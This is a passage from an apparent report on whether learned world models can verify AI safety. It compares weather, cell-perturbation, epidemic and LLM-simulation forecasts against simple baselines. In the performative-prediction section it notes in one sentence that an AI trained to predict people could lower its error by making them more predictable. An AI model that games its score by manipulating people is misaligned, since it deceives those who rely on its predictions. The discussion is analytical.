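A lower score is better. The first term is the average error of the members. The second reduces the score more when the members differ more, so an ensemble that represents the uncertainty accurately can beat a single forecast. If three members predict 30, 32 and 34 degrees and the temperature turns out to be 33, the score is 1.67 − 0.89 = 0.78. A single forecast of 32 would score 1.

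GenCast was tested on weather from 2019, which was not in its training data. It scored significantly better than ENS on 97.4 per cent of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time (how far ahead the forecast is). The researchers scored each system against the analysis that matched its own starting data, so the targets differed slightly. They also gave ENS a small advantage, because its starting states could use up to two hours of additional observations.

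### Learned forecasts in daily use

On 1 July 2025, ECMWF started running a learned ensemble, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), alongside its physical one (ECMWF, 2025). AIFS produces 51 forecasts at a time. ECMWF has since found that AIFS's medium-range errors are typically 5 to 15 per cent lower than the physical system's. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* adds that AIFS predicts the tracks of tropical cyclones much better but tends to underpredict their strength.

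Qubit's *Jelentősen javul a középtávú időjárás-előrejelzés néhány új fejlesztésnek köszönhetően* (2026) describes an upgrade that added learned forecasts of ocean waves and snow cover to the system. Snell's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) reports experimental forecasts up to six weeks ahead. In the United States, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) runs a learned single forecast, a learned ensemble and a hybrid that combines learned and physical members. The single forecast needs 0.3 per cent of the computing resources of its physical counterpart, according to Jacobs in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power*.

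NOAA and ECMWF both still use physical models. NOAA says its learned models supplement the physical ones, and one of its modelling chiefs attributes much of the learned models' skill to training on analyses, which come largely from physical models. ECMWF's *Building shared foundations for machine-learned weather prediction* notes that the learned systems in operation still take their starting states from conventional data assimilation. In November 2026 ECMWF announced that it was bringing a system that predicts directly from observations into real time, which could eventually reduce this dependence.

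### What a calibrated forecast looks like

To check calibration, we group forecasts by probability and count how often the event happened in each group. Suppose two systems forecast the chance of dangerous heat in a city for each of 1,000 days, and both use only three probabilities.

| Forecast probability | Days | Hot days if calibrated | Hot days, system A | Hot days, system B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
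| 4% | 500 | 20 | 21 | 50 |
| 30% | 300 | 90 | 88 | 95 |
| 70% | 200 | 140 | 141 | 105 |
| All | 1,000 | 250 | 250 | 250 |

Both systems predict the right total, but only A is calibrated. Heat occurred on 10 per cent of the days that B gave a 4 per cent chance of heat, and on 53 per cent of the days that it gave a 70 per cent chance. B is overconfident in both directions, but this doesn't show in the total because the errors cancel.

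This matters when people act on the forecasts. Suppose preparing for heat costs 1 unit and being unprepared when it arrives costs 20. As Price and colleagues explain, the best rule is to prepare whenever the probability exceeds the ratio of the cost to the loss, here 5 per cent. Users of either system will therefore not prepare on the 500 days with a forecast of 4 per cent. Preparing on all of those days would cost 500 units, while not preparing costs users of A 420 units and users of B 1,000. In a similar test on rare heat, with the same cost-to-loss ratio, GenCast's forecasts had 1.9 times the economic value of those from ENS.

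Useful forecasts must be calibrated and must also separate dangerous days from safe ones. A system that forecast 25 per cent every day would be perfectly calibrated in this example, but its forecasts wouldn't show which days to prepare for.

### Records outside the training data

Average scores depend mostly on ordinary weather, but warnings matter most when a place has weather it has never had before. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) examines cases in which temperature or wind broke the 1979–2017 record for the same place and calendar month. In 2020 there were 162,751 such heat records, counting each grid point and time separately. HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physical forecast, predicted heat, cold and wind records more accurately than three learned models at nearly all lead times. The learned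 models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if there were a soft limit on how extreme their predictions could be.

All three learned models produce a single forecast, so some of this ceiling may come from predicting the mean. Scoring only the cases in which a record occurred ignores false alarms, so it favours models that predict too many records. To address this, Zhang and colleagues ran a second test on cases in which the forecast exceeded the record, and HRES performed best there too.

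Zhang then worked with other statisticians on a broader comparison. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, tested HRES and three learned models on records in 2022. For every 100 heat records that occurred, their published rates imply these numbers:

| Model | Records predicted | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physical) | 53 | 47 | 99 |
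| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES found the most records but also raised the most false alarms. It scored best when false alarms didn't count, and worst at longer lead times when false alarms were penalised more heavily than misses. Once Biegert and colleagues separated miscalibration from the ability to tell likely records from unlikely ones, the models looked much more alike. A safety evaluator would usually care more about misses, which favours HRES in this table, but a calibrated probability is more useful because each user can choose a warning threshold.

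*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares ensembles. It tests the operational version of GenCast and its successor, WeatherNext 2, on heat over land in 2022. It also tests ENS, with and without a standard statistical correction based on its past errors. The middle columns show how many events occurred for every 100 implied by the probabilities forecast three days ahead. The last column gives the range over lead times from 12 hours to five days.

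| Ensemble | Temperatures in the local top tenth | Heat records | Records hotter than every member |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENS | 114 | 148 | 39–45% |
| ENS, corrected | 89 | 72 | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 94–96 | 94–96 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | About 100 | 97 | 9–17% |

ENS underestimated the chance of records by a third, and the corrected version overestimated it. The learned ensembles were close to calibrated even for records. These ratios have the same weakness as the totals for systems A and B, but the learned models also did better on scores that penalise errors in each individual forecast. When predicting three days ahead whether a record would occur, WeatherNext 2 improved on ENS by 24 per cent.

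The ranking depends partly on which data the forecasts are checked against. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's operational analysis, which contained 795,818 record cases. ERA5 contained 622,799, and only 317,268 appeared in both. Against ERA5, the learned models lost much of their advantage, and ENS beat them on some tests of whether a record would occur. Against 5,778 weather stations, the learned models again outperformed ENS, but 50 to 52 per cent of station records were hotter than every learned forecast, compared with 62 to 63 per cent for ENS. A warning system based on raw forecasts from either type of model would have missed at least half of these records.

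A record temperature in London may still be within a global model's training range, because the training data includes 40-degree temperatures in other places. The model may be able to apply what it learned from them. Wessel and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out poor forecasts of weather unlike anything in the training data. They tested one variable in one year, using the version of ENS that was running in 2022.

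Tropical cyclones are harder to predict because their strength depends on small structures that coarse data blur. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard et al., 2026) tested learned ensembles on 178 cyclones. WeatherNext 2 predicted locations better than ENS for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms from 2025 that had enough usable tracks. But WeatherNext 2 and GenCast both predicted peak winds that were too weak, and ENS was more accurate. ERA5, on which the learned models were trained, underestimates the strongest cyclone winds, and the models kept much of this bias even after further training on ECMWF's operational analyses. This inherited bias is the error that matters most here for safety, because a test against ERA5 alone would partly conceal it.

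### Predicting a cell's response to an altered gene

A cell copies its active genes into RNA, so biologists measure a gene's activity by the amount of RNA it produces. In a Perturb-seq experiment, they alter chosen genes in many cells at once and then count the RNA in each cell. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* trains and tests its model on experiments that altered 1,092 genes in one type of cell and 1,543 in another, with more than 170,000 cells of each type.

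A model trained on these data fits the definition of a world model. The state is the activity of nearly 20,000 genes, the action is the alteration, and the model predicts the activity that follows. A drug company could use a good model to predict what would happen if it blocked a gene nobody had yet altered in that type of cell. Several groups have trained neural networks on millions of cells, hoping the networks would learn enough to make such predictions.

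*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, *Nature Methods*, 2025) compared seven deep-learning models with very simple baselines. The first test used cells in which researchers had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. Most of the models trained on all the single-gene changes and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of changing the other 62 pairs. The study repeated this with five random divisions of the data.

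The main rival just adds the two separate effects. If $y^{\varnothing}$ is the activity of untreated cells and $y^A$ and $y^B$ are the results of changing one gene, the prediction for both changes is

$$\hat{y}^{AB} = y^A + y^B - y^{\varnothing}$$

Suppose a third gene's activity, measured on a logarithmic scale, is 5.0 in untreated cells, 6.0 after the first change and 5.5 after the second. The formula adds both increases to 5.0 and predicts 6.5 for the two changes together. It uses no data from the pairs and can't represent any interaction between genes, yet all seven models had substantially larger errors.

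Addition works well because interactions are uncommon. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of gene pair and measured gene, or about 4 per cent. In the example, a measured activity of 5.8 would mean that the changes partly cancel (a buffering interaction), while 7.5 would mean that they reinforce each other (a synergistic one).

A more complex model should add the interactions, so the researchers also tested whether the models could find them. None did better than a rule that predicts no change. That rule would predict 5.0 in the example, well below the sum of 6.5, so it predicts a buffering interaction wherever the separate effects are large. The deep-learning models also predicted mostly buffering. They rarely predicted synergy, and those predictions were usually wrong.

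A second test asked for the effect of changing a gene that the models had never seen altered. Here the simplest rival predicts the average result of all the changes in the training data, whichever gene is altered. Another is a linear model,

$$Y \approx G W P^{T} + b$$

in which $G$ describes each measured gene with ten numbers, $P$ does the same for each altered gene, $W$ links the two, and $b$ is the average. On three datasets, no deep-learning model consistently beat either one. The best method was the linear model with a $P$ learned from a separate set of alterations, which for two of the three datasets came from a different type of cell. Descriptions of genes that neural networks had learned from millions of unaltered cells helped only a little.

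The comparison covers only four datasets, all from cancer cells, and the researchers did not remove experiments in which the alteration might have failed, though they asked the models' developers to check their code. Other groups have found the same pattern. *Systema* reports that averages did about as well as three established models on ten datasets. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), who work at Pfizer, beat the best deep-learning models with a simple method in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*.

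### The Virtual Cell Challenge and the dispute over scores

A model can have a low error by predicting the average, without predicting the effects on particular genes that the user wants to know. *AI Scientists for Building Virtual-Cell Models* (2025) explains that this is because overall scores depend mainly on very active genes, which change little between experiments.

In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, launched the Virtual Cell Challenge, a competition to predict the effects of altering genes. *PRiMeFlow* (2026) describes its three core scores. One is the average error. Another measures how many of the genes that really changed appear among the predicted changes. The third, the perturbation discrimination score, tests whether the prediction for an alteration is closer to its own result than to the results of the others. If the right result ranks $r$th in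 closeness among $N$ alterations, the score is

$$1 - \frac{r - 1}{N}$$

With 100 alterations, a prediction scores 0.91 if the result of the alteration it was made for is the tenth closest to it. A model that always predicts the average has a mean score of about 0.5, because its one prediction is close to some results and far from others. This score can therefore be used to detect a weakness that the average error doesn't show.

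The perturbation discrimination score has its own weakness, since a model can improve its score by predicting changes that are too large. Suppose one alteration raises gene 1 by 4 units and another raises gene 2 by 1, and we measure distance by adding up the differences over both genes. If a model predicts that the first alteration raises gene 1 by 1, its prediction is 3 units from the correct result but only 2 from the other alteration's result, so it scores 0.5. If it predicts a rise of 8, its prediction is 4 units from the correct result and 9 from the other, so it gets a perfect score despite the larger error. *Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score* (2025) examines this sensitivity to the size of the predicted changes.

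Researchers have responded by adding more scores. The competition later expanded its set to seven. *Lingshu-Cell* (2026), which presents a "cellular world model", also uses seven, and *VCBench* (2026) lists 26. A model's developers can probably find a few on which it does well. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* reports that the large pretrained models do better than the simple rivals on some measures in recent benchmarks, but considers the question open. It recommends choosing measures to suit the intended use. For a safety check, that would mean scoring how often the model misses a harmful change, which few of these general measures reflect.

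### Why the atmosphere is easier to learn

Weather researchers started with equations that describe how air moves. Learned weather models don't have to contain these equations, but they benefit from them because their training data and starting states come from physical simulations combined with measurements. Nobody has comparable equations for a whole cell, so no simulator can fill the gaps between experiments.

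Weather models also have far more relevant data to learn from than cell models do. Forty years of weather data contain about 29,000 half-day steps, and each shows the result of the same physical processes at more than a million grid points. A cell biologist can measure hundreds of thousands of cells but have data on only a few hundred different alterations to them.

Much of a cell's state is also hidden. RNA counts leave out the amounts and locations of proteins, which carry out most of the cell's functions. Measuring RNA usually destroys the cell, so researchers have to compare altered cells with different, unaltered ones. Weather forecasters can't observe the whole atmosphere either, but they use new observations to correct their estimate of the same atmosphere several times a day.

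The last difference is that a cell model has to predict the results of interventions. GenCast's formula contains states but no actions, because a forecast doesn't change the weather, even if it changes what people do. Nobody has tried most of the possible interventions on cells. The 19,264 genes measured in the first test could form about 185 million pairs, and the dataset covered 124 of them. Different doses, cell types and combinations of three genes add many more possibilities. The need to predict interventions also helps explain why data from other alterations improved predictions more than data from undisturbed cells did. GenCast would have a similar lack of relevant data if it were used to predict what would happen after a government sprayed particles into the upper atmosphere.

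### Asking whether a new molecule is toxic

Suppose an AI system designs a molecule for a medicine and a verifier has to decide whether it is toxic. *PerturbNet predicts single-cell responses to unseen chemical and genetic perturbations* and *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* describe models that already accept chemicals as well as altered genes. But besides the change in gene activity, the verifier needs to know how much of the molecule reaches each organ, what the liver turns it into, and whether the change in a cell is harmful or temporary. Skalse's imagined model of the human body would have to cover all of this. Researchers still disagree about whether learned models can predict the changes in gene activity better than an average does.

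A good average score could be misleading here, just as SafePred could be right about more than 90 per cent of computer actions and still miss most of the unsafe ones. A model calibrated on test molecules may also not stay calibrated, because an AI system searching for new medicines will propose molecules unlike those in the test.

Synergy is a particular concern because two drugs that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. The additive formula cannot predict synergy, and the deep-learning models in the *Nature Methods* comparison predicted it poorly between genes. That comparison didn't test drugs, but it gives no reason to trust such models to predict the effects of drug combinations.

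For an unfamiliar molecule, an accurate answer is therefore likely to be a wide range of probabilities, as it was for an unfamiliar DNA sequence. Such a model can still help researchers decide which molecules to test first, and a credible prediction of harm is a good reason to stop. A prediction of safety should not replace laboratory tests. As in Skalse's chess example, researchers would need about 3,000 tests with no failures to be confident that fewer than one in 1,000 approved molecules are toxic. Each toxicity outcome requires its own study, whereas weather stations can supply 3,000 outcomes in a day, although readings from neighbouring stations are not independent.

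## Modelling epidemics when people react

Unlike a weather forecast, an epidemic forecast can change what it predicts. A forecast of rising infections can persuade people to stay at home, so that fewer fall ill than predicted. An epidemic model therefore has to predict people's behaviour as well as the spread of the virus. A world model used to judge an AI system also has to predict people's behaviour if the system's effects depend on how people respond to it.

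### An epidemic with and without reactions

The susceptible-infected-recovered (SIR) model divides a population of $N$ people into those who can catch a disease ($S$), those who are infectious ($I$) and those who have recovered and are immune ($R$):

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\frac{\beta S I}{N} \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\beta S I}{N} - \gamma I \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I$$

The contact rate $\beta$ is the number of people an infectious person would infect per week if everyone else were susceptible, and $\gamma$ is the rate at which infectious people recover. The number of infectious people grows as long as $\beta S/N$ is greater than $\gamma$.

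Suppose a town of 10,000 has 100 infectious residents and nobody is immune yet. We set $\beta$ to 1 and $\gamma$ to 0.5 and calculate one week at a time. In the first week there are 1 × 9,900 × 100 / 10,000 = 99 new infections and 50 recoveries, which leaves 149 people infectious. The number of infectious people peaks at 1,793 in week 10, when fewer than half the residents are still susceptible.

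Now suppose residents read the number of new cases reported last week, $C_{t-1}$, and see fewer people when it is high:

$$\beta_t = \frac{1}{1 + C_{t-1}/200}$$

With 200 reported cases, the contact rate halves. We assume that the town reports every infection and had reported none before the first week.

| End of week | Infectious, fixed contact rate | Infectious, residents react | Contact rate when residents react |
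|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 149 | 149 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 221 | 172 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 467 | 221 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 905 | 256 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 1,474 | 277 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 1,793 | 286 | 0.58 |

Both columns have the same data for the first week, so a forecaster who has seen only that week can't tell which column the town will follow. By week 10, the forecasts differ by a factor of six.

Epidemiologists have long known how to add such a reaction. *From Risk Perception to Behavior* (2026) traces the idea to models from 2009 and 2012 in which reports about an epidemic affect people's awareness of risk, which in turn affects how they protect themselves. Finding the right number to replace 200 is much harder, because it can't be learned by studying the virus and may change as people get tired of staying at home. Modellers could allow for every possible reaction, as Dalrymple and colleagues do, but a range from 286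 to 1,793 is too wide for a hospital to plan its beds.

### The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub

A laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020 with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anyone who used a standard format could submit predictions. By May 2022 the hub held over 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

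Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 28 models on weekly deaths over 79 weeks. Each forecast consisted of 23 quantiles, which define a set of prediction intervals. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the outcome $y$ with probability $1-\alpha$, the score is

$$\text{IS}_\alpha = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l - y,\ 0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y - u,\ 0)$$

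Lower scores are better. If a 50 per cent interval runs from 40 to 60 deaths and 55 people die, the score is 20, the width of the interval. If 30 people die, which is 10 below the interval, the score is 20 + 4 × 10 = 60. Wide intervals and intervals that miss the outcome therefore both raise the score. The weighted interval score combines the scores of all the intervals with the error of the median. Cramer and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty of each model's forecasts, then divided the model's score by that of a baseline that predicts no change from the latest week.

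| Model | Error relative to the baseline | Outcomes inside the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 93% |
| Karlen-pypm | 0.64 | 86% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 88% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 1.37 | 31% |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 3.17 | 87% |

The Hub's ensemble combined the submitted forecasts, for most of the period by taking their median at each quantile. It was only slightly more accurate than the best single model, but much more consistent. It was the only model to beat the baseline in every location, and it ranked in the top half for more than three quarters of its predictions, although it ranked first less often than any other model. This consistency was valuable because nobody knew in advance which model would do well.

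Forecasts of deaths four weeks ahead had about 76 per cent more error than forecasts one week ahead. Two teams also made forecasts 20 weeks ahead for every state, and their error was 2.9 to 4 times their one-week error. Most models' intervals widened enough between one and four weeks ahead that the share of outcomes inside them hardly changed. That share fell more for influenza forecasts. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports that the share inside the ensemble's 95 per cent intervals fell from 90 to 84 per cent between one and four weeks ahead in the first season, and from 86 to 78 per cent in the second.

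The COVID-19 models did worst when trends changed. They generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while deaths were falling. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95 per cent intervals contained fewer than 80 per cent of outcomes.

Case forecasts were less reliable than death forecasts. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, found that only 7 of 22 teams beat the baseline at state level, although their abstract says that most forecasts did. The 95 per cent intervals contained the reported number less than half the time as cases grew in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In its last set, the intervals missed the reported number in most locations, even one week ahead.

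Deaths are easier to predict than cases because many of the people who will die in the next few weeks are already infected, and modellers can estimate their number from case reports. Next month's cases depend on contacts between people that haven't happened yet. The models' good record on deaths is therefore weak evidence that they could predict how people would react. Only 3 of the 26 case models that Lopez and colleagues examined assumed that behaviour would change during the forecast period.

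Neither evaluation can show how much of the error came from behaviour, since new variants and reporting delays also caused surprises, and the Hub did not collect versions of each model with and without reactions. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* reports that forecasts there tended to predict substantially larger peaks than occurred, which is the direction of error the town example would suggest.

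### Forecasts and scenarios

The Hub asked for unconditional forecasts, which should allow for every way that policy and behaviour might change. If $b$ stands for one possible course of behaviour, such a forecast is

$$p(y) = \sum_b p(b)\,p(y \mid b)$$

If the town's residents react with probability 0.6, the forecast for week 10 is a 60 per cent chance of 286 infectious people and a 40 per cent chance of 1,793. A scenario gives only one of the terms $p(y \mid b)$, such as the number of infections if everyone ignores the reports. It can be correct even if its assumption never holds. Cramer and colleagues note that most teams submitted forecasts in between, which relied on stated or unstated assumptions about policy and behaviour.

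Researchers can score unconditional forecasts every week, but they can check a scenario only if its assumptions hold. If a mayor closes the schools, nobody sees what would have happened had they stayed open. A safety evaluator needs such conditional predictions to compare an AI system's action with a counterfactual baseline. Even an excellent score at the Hub would be only indirect evidence that a model can make them.

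### When a fitted relationship stops holding

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas explained why equations fitted to past data could mislead economists who used them to predict the effects of untried policies. The relationships in the data depended partly on what people expected the government to do, so a change of policy could change them too. This argument became known as the Lucas critique.

In the town whose residents react, a modeller who looks only at weeks 8 to 10 will find a steady contact rate of about 0.58 and may take it for a fixed property of the town, although it is a result of publishing case numbers. Suppose the council then stops publishing them and residents go back to their usual habits. A model fitted to those weeks predicts 143 new infections in week 11. The actual number is 247, because the contact rate is 1 again and 86 per cent of residents are still susceptible.

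Lucas's critique is a reason to model how people decide, as the formula for $\beta_t$ does, instead of just extrapolating what they did. The formula correctly predicts the rebound, because people don't reduce their contacts when no cases are reported. But it too could fail under a policy that changes how people respond to a given number of reported cases, such as paying them to stay at home.

### Predictions that change their own outcome

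Publishing a forecast is also an intervention. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) defines a prediction as performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In its first example, a bank predicts that a borrower has a high risk of default and therefore charges them more interest, which makes default more likely.

Suppose a town would have 300 cases next week if nobody published a forecast, and that people's reaction to a published forecast prevents one case for every two forecast. A forecast of $f$ then leads to $300 - 0.5f$ cases. The health department publishes 300, and 150 people fall ill. It retrains its model on that result and publishes 150 the next time. Conditions are otherwise the same, and 225 people fall ill. With further retraining, the next forecasts are 225, 188 and 206, gradually approaching 200. A forecast of 200 leads to 200 cases, so retraining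 no longer changes it.

Perdomo and colleagues call such a prediction performatively stable. If $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ measures the error, then a stable model satisfies

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\ \ell(Z; \theta)$$

In other words, no other model would fit the data better once people have reacted to this one.

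Retraining doesn't always lead to the stable forecast. If people react three times as strongly, a forecast of $f$ leads to $300 - 1.5f$ cases and the stable forecast is 120. But a department that starts at 130 will then publish 105, 143 and 86 as it retrains, moving further from 120 each time.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions:

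- The error function is strongly convex. It curves upwards by at least some amount $\gamma$ in every direction, so each set of data has one clearly best model.
- The error function is smooth. Its slope changes at a rate of at most $\beta$ as the model or the data change. (These symbols are unrelated to those in the SIR equations.)
- The data are not too sensitive to the model. If the parameters change by one unit, the resulting distribution moves by at most $\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$.

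For the squared error of a single number, $\gamma/\beta$ is 1. The sensitivity is 0.5 in the first town and 1.5 in the second, which is why only the first settles down. Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is not met. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) relaxes the limit on sensitivity when only part of the data reacts. If half of the second town ignored the forecasts, the overall sensitivity would be 0.75 and retraining would converge.

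The theorem assumes that the same model always produces the same reaction. In a real epidemic, people may stop believing the forecasts or a new variant may frighten them, so the stable point can move before retraining reaches it.

Reaching the stable point is also not necessarily good. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which the only stable model has the largest error of any model once people's reactions are included. An accurate forecast also may not be the one that helps people most. In the first town, the stable forecast of 200 leads to 200 cases, while the false forecast of 300 leads to 150, at least until residents notice that the department exaggerates.

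A forecaster judged only on accuracy can also have a reason to exaggerate, as a coin example from Perdomo and colleagues shows. Suppose the chance of heads is 70 per cent plus a tenth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50 per cent. A forecast of 72.2 per cent is stable and calibrated, because it leads to a 72.2 per cent chance of heads. A forecast of 75 per cent leads to only a 72.5 per cent chance, but it has a lower average squared error because it makes the outcome slightly more certain. An AI system trained to predict people accurately could likewise improve its score by making them more predictable.

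### Simulating people with language models

Some researchers hope language models can simulate the human reactions that epidemic models lack. *The Epi-LLM Framework* (Ferencz, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) bases its simulation on a phone game played at the American University of Iraq-Baghdad. On each of 15 days, players could quarantine and earn 5 points, or stay active and earn 10 or 15 points but risk a simulated infection. The researchers gave language-model agents the health beliefs that players had reported in a survey, and let the agents make the same daily choice.

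On day six, 58 to 65 per cent of the agents were in quarantine, and fewer were infected at the peak than in a simulation without quarantine. Of the agents' beliefs, how severe they thought the disease was best predicted their choices. But by a rough measure, their beliefs and the size of the reward together explained only about 5.5 per cent of the variation in their choices, compared with 7.2 per cent for the human players. The size of the epidemic also depended on which language model the researchers used. Agents based on Llama 3 70B stayed in quarantine longer and had the fewest infections. Telling agents that they lived in China, Iraq, Kenya or the United Kingdom did not produce cultural differences.

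The best-known attempt to simulate particular people dates from 2024, when researchers at Stanford and elsewhere used an AI interviewer to question 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. A language model read each transcript and answered survey questions as that person. It matched people's answers 85 per cent as often as they matched their own answers when asked again two weeks later. But even always choosing the most common answer would score 75 per cent on the same measure, based on the data of the current version of the paper, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024).

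The current version repeats the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5 and adds survey answers to the transcripts.

| Method | Survey answers matched | Error in economic games (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, or average choice | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Simulation from interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Simulation from interview and survey | 72.8% | 0.29 |
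| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

Knowing more about a person clearly helped predict what they would say, but not what they would do in games for real money. In those games, no simulation was reliably better than assuming that everyone makes the average choice. The simulated people stayed too close to the choices that would earn them the most.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested "digital twins", simulations of individuals built from over 500 of each person's survey answers. The twins had done well on withheld questions from the same survey. But when the people and their twins took part in 19 new studies, the average correlation between a twin's answers and its person's was only 0.20. The twins were no more accurate than simulations given only demographic facts, although they captured differences between people somewhat better.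 Park and colleagues later found less stereotyping with richer data and a newer model, so part of this weakness may be temporary. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out that predicting withheld answers doesn't establish how many real people a study could do without.

### From survey answers to the effect of an intervention

The effect of an intervention is a difference between two averages, and a simulation can predict both averages fairly well and still get the difference wrong. Suppose a health warning raises people's average support for masks from 50 to 52 on a 100-point scale. A simulation that predicts 49 and 55 is off by only 1 and 3 points, but it triples the effect. Another simulation might predict 40 and 42, which gets the effect exactly right even though both averages are off by 10 points.

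*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) shows that this happens in practice. Li and Ji used three language models to simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries in an experiment on climate messages. The simulated answers were off by 24 to 26 points on average, compared with 23 to 24 for simple regressions fitted to human data. But the language models' estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 points, compared with 4 for the regressions. Across countries, the accuracy of the answers was almost unrelated to that of the effects, with a correlation of 0.10.

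Choosing the simulation with the most realistic answers could make the estimates of effects worse. Showing the models examples of similar people's answers reduced the error in the answers but increased the error in the effects in eight of nine comparisons. The largest errors were in what people did. The simulated people acted on their opinions much more than real people do. The correlation between believing in climate change and taking action was only 0.11 in the human data, but ranged from 0.39 to 0.75 in the simulations, depending on the prompt. Li and Ji tested small, older models, so the errors may differ in size for current ones.

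The exaggeration also appears in stronger models. With Claude Opus 5.5 and the richest data, Park and colleagues still got effects that were typically 4.9 times too large, although the simulations ranked the effects of their five experiments almost correctly. Ashokkumar and colleagues also found that simulated effects correlated well with real ones but were too large, across many more experiments, according to *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026). Simulations may therefore help a health department choose which of several warnings to try first, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether a warning alone will stop an outbreak, because an exaggerated effect would make a weak measure look sufficient.

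When people react in surprising ways, a model can get even the direction of a policy's effect wrong. When some daycare centres started fining parents for arriving late, more parents came late, perhaps because the fine seemed like a price they could pay. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested whether language models could predict the outcomes of such policies. The models were right about the fines only 39 per cent of the time.

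A simulated experiment can also change more than the researcher intends. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) argues that such an experiment is really an observational study. For example, if the prompt adds a political statement before a question, the language model may infer that the person it is simulating has different politics. The simulated people who receive the statement then differ from those who don't in their politics as well, a difference that random assignment prevents in a real experiment. *From Plausible to Causal* (Goyal and Chandrasekharan, 2026) recommends treating any estimated effect as a fact about the simulator, which matters for policy only as far as the simulator resembles the real community.

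Accuracy on survey answers is thus good evidence that a simulation captures what people say under present conditions. Before trusting its predictions of what people will do after an intervention, researchers would need to compare it with experiments that measured people's behaviour after similar interventions. Where no such data exist, *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) recommends treating simulated results as hypotheses and testing them on small samples of people. A trial with volunteers who don't interact could show how a warning changes one person's plans, but people in an epidemic also respond to each other, so simulations of a whole town would need to be checked against experiments with groups.

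## Recovering a world model from an agent's behaviour

Even when nobody can write or train an accurate enough world model, for example of people in an epidemic, a capable AI agent may already have learned one. A verifier can't use that model while it exists only inside the agent, but Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain assumptions, people can reconstruct such a model from the agent's choices alone.

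The result bears on an old dispute about whether agents need an internal model of the world to behave intelligently. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that they could do so just by reacting to what they sense. Many of today's agents are "model-free", meaning that their designers gave them no explicit world model. If the theorem's assumptions hold, a model-free agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals has still learned a world model.

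### What the agent must be able to do

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and that some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent observes the state exactly and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. The rainwater tank meets these assumptions if the agent sees the true water level instead of an unreliable gauge, and if we treat a flood as one more state from which the household recovers.

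A goal is a sequence of steps such as "at some point, be at level 8 and hold" or "have a flood in the next hour", and its depth is the number of steps. A compound goal can be achieved by completing any one of several sequences, and its depth is the number of steps in the longest. The failure rate $\delta$ measures how far the agent may fall short of the best possible policy. If the best policy would achieve a goal with probability 0.8 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the agent must achieve it with probability at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

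If the agent keeps within this failure rate on every goal up to depth $n$, its choices determine an estimate $\hat{P}$ of each transition probability $P$, with

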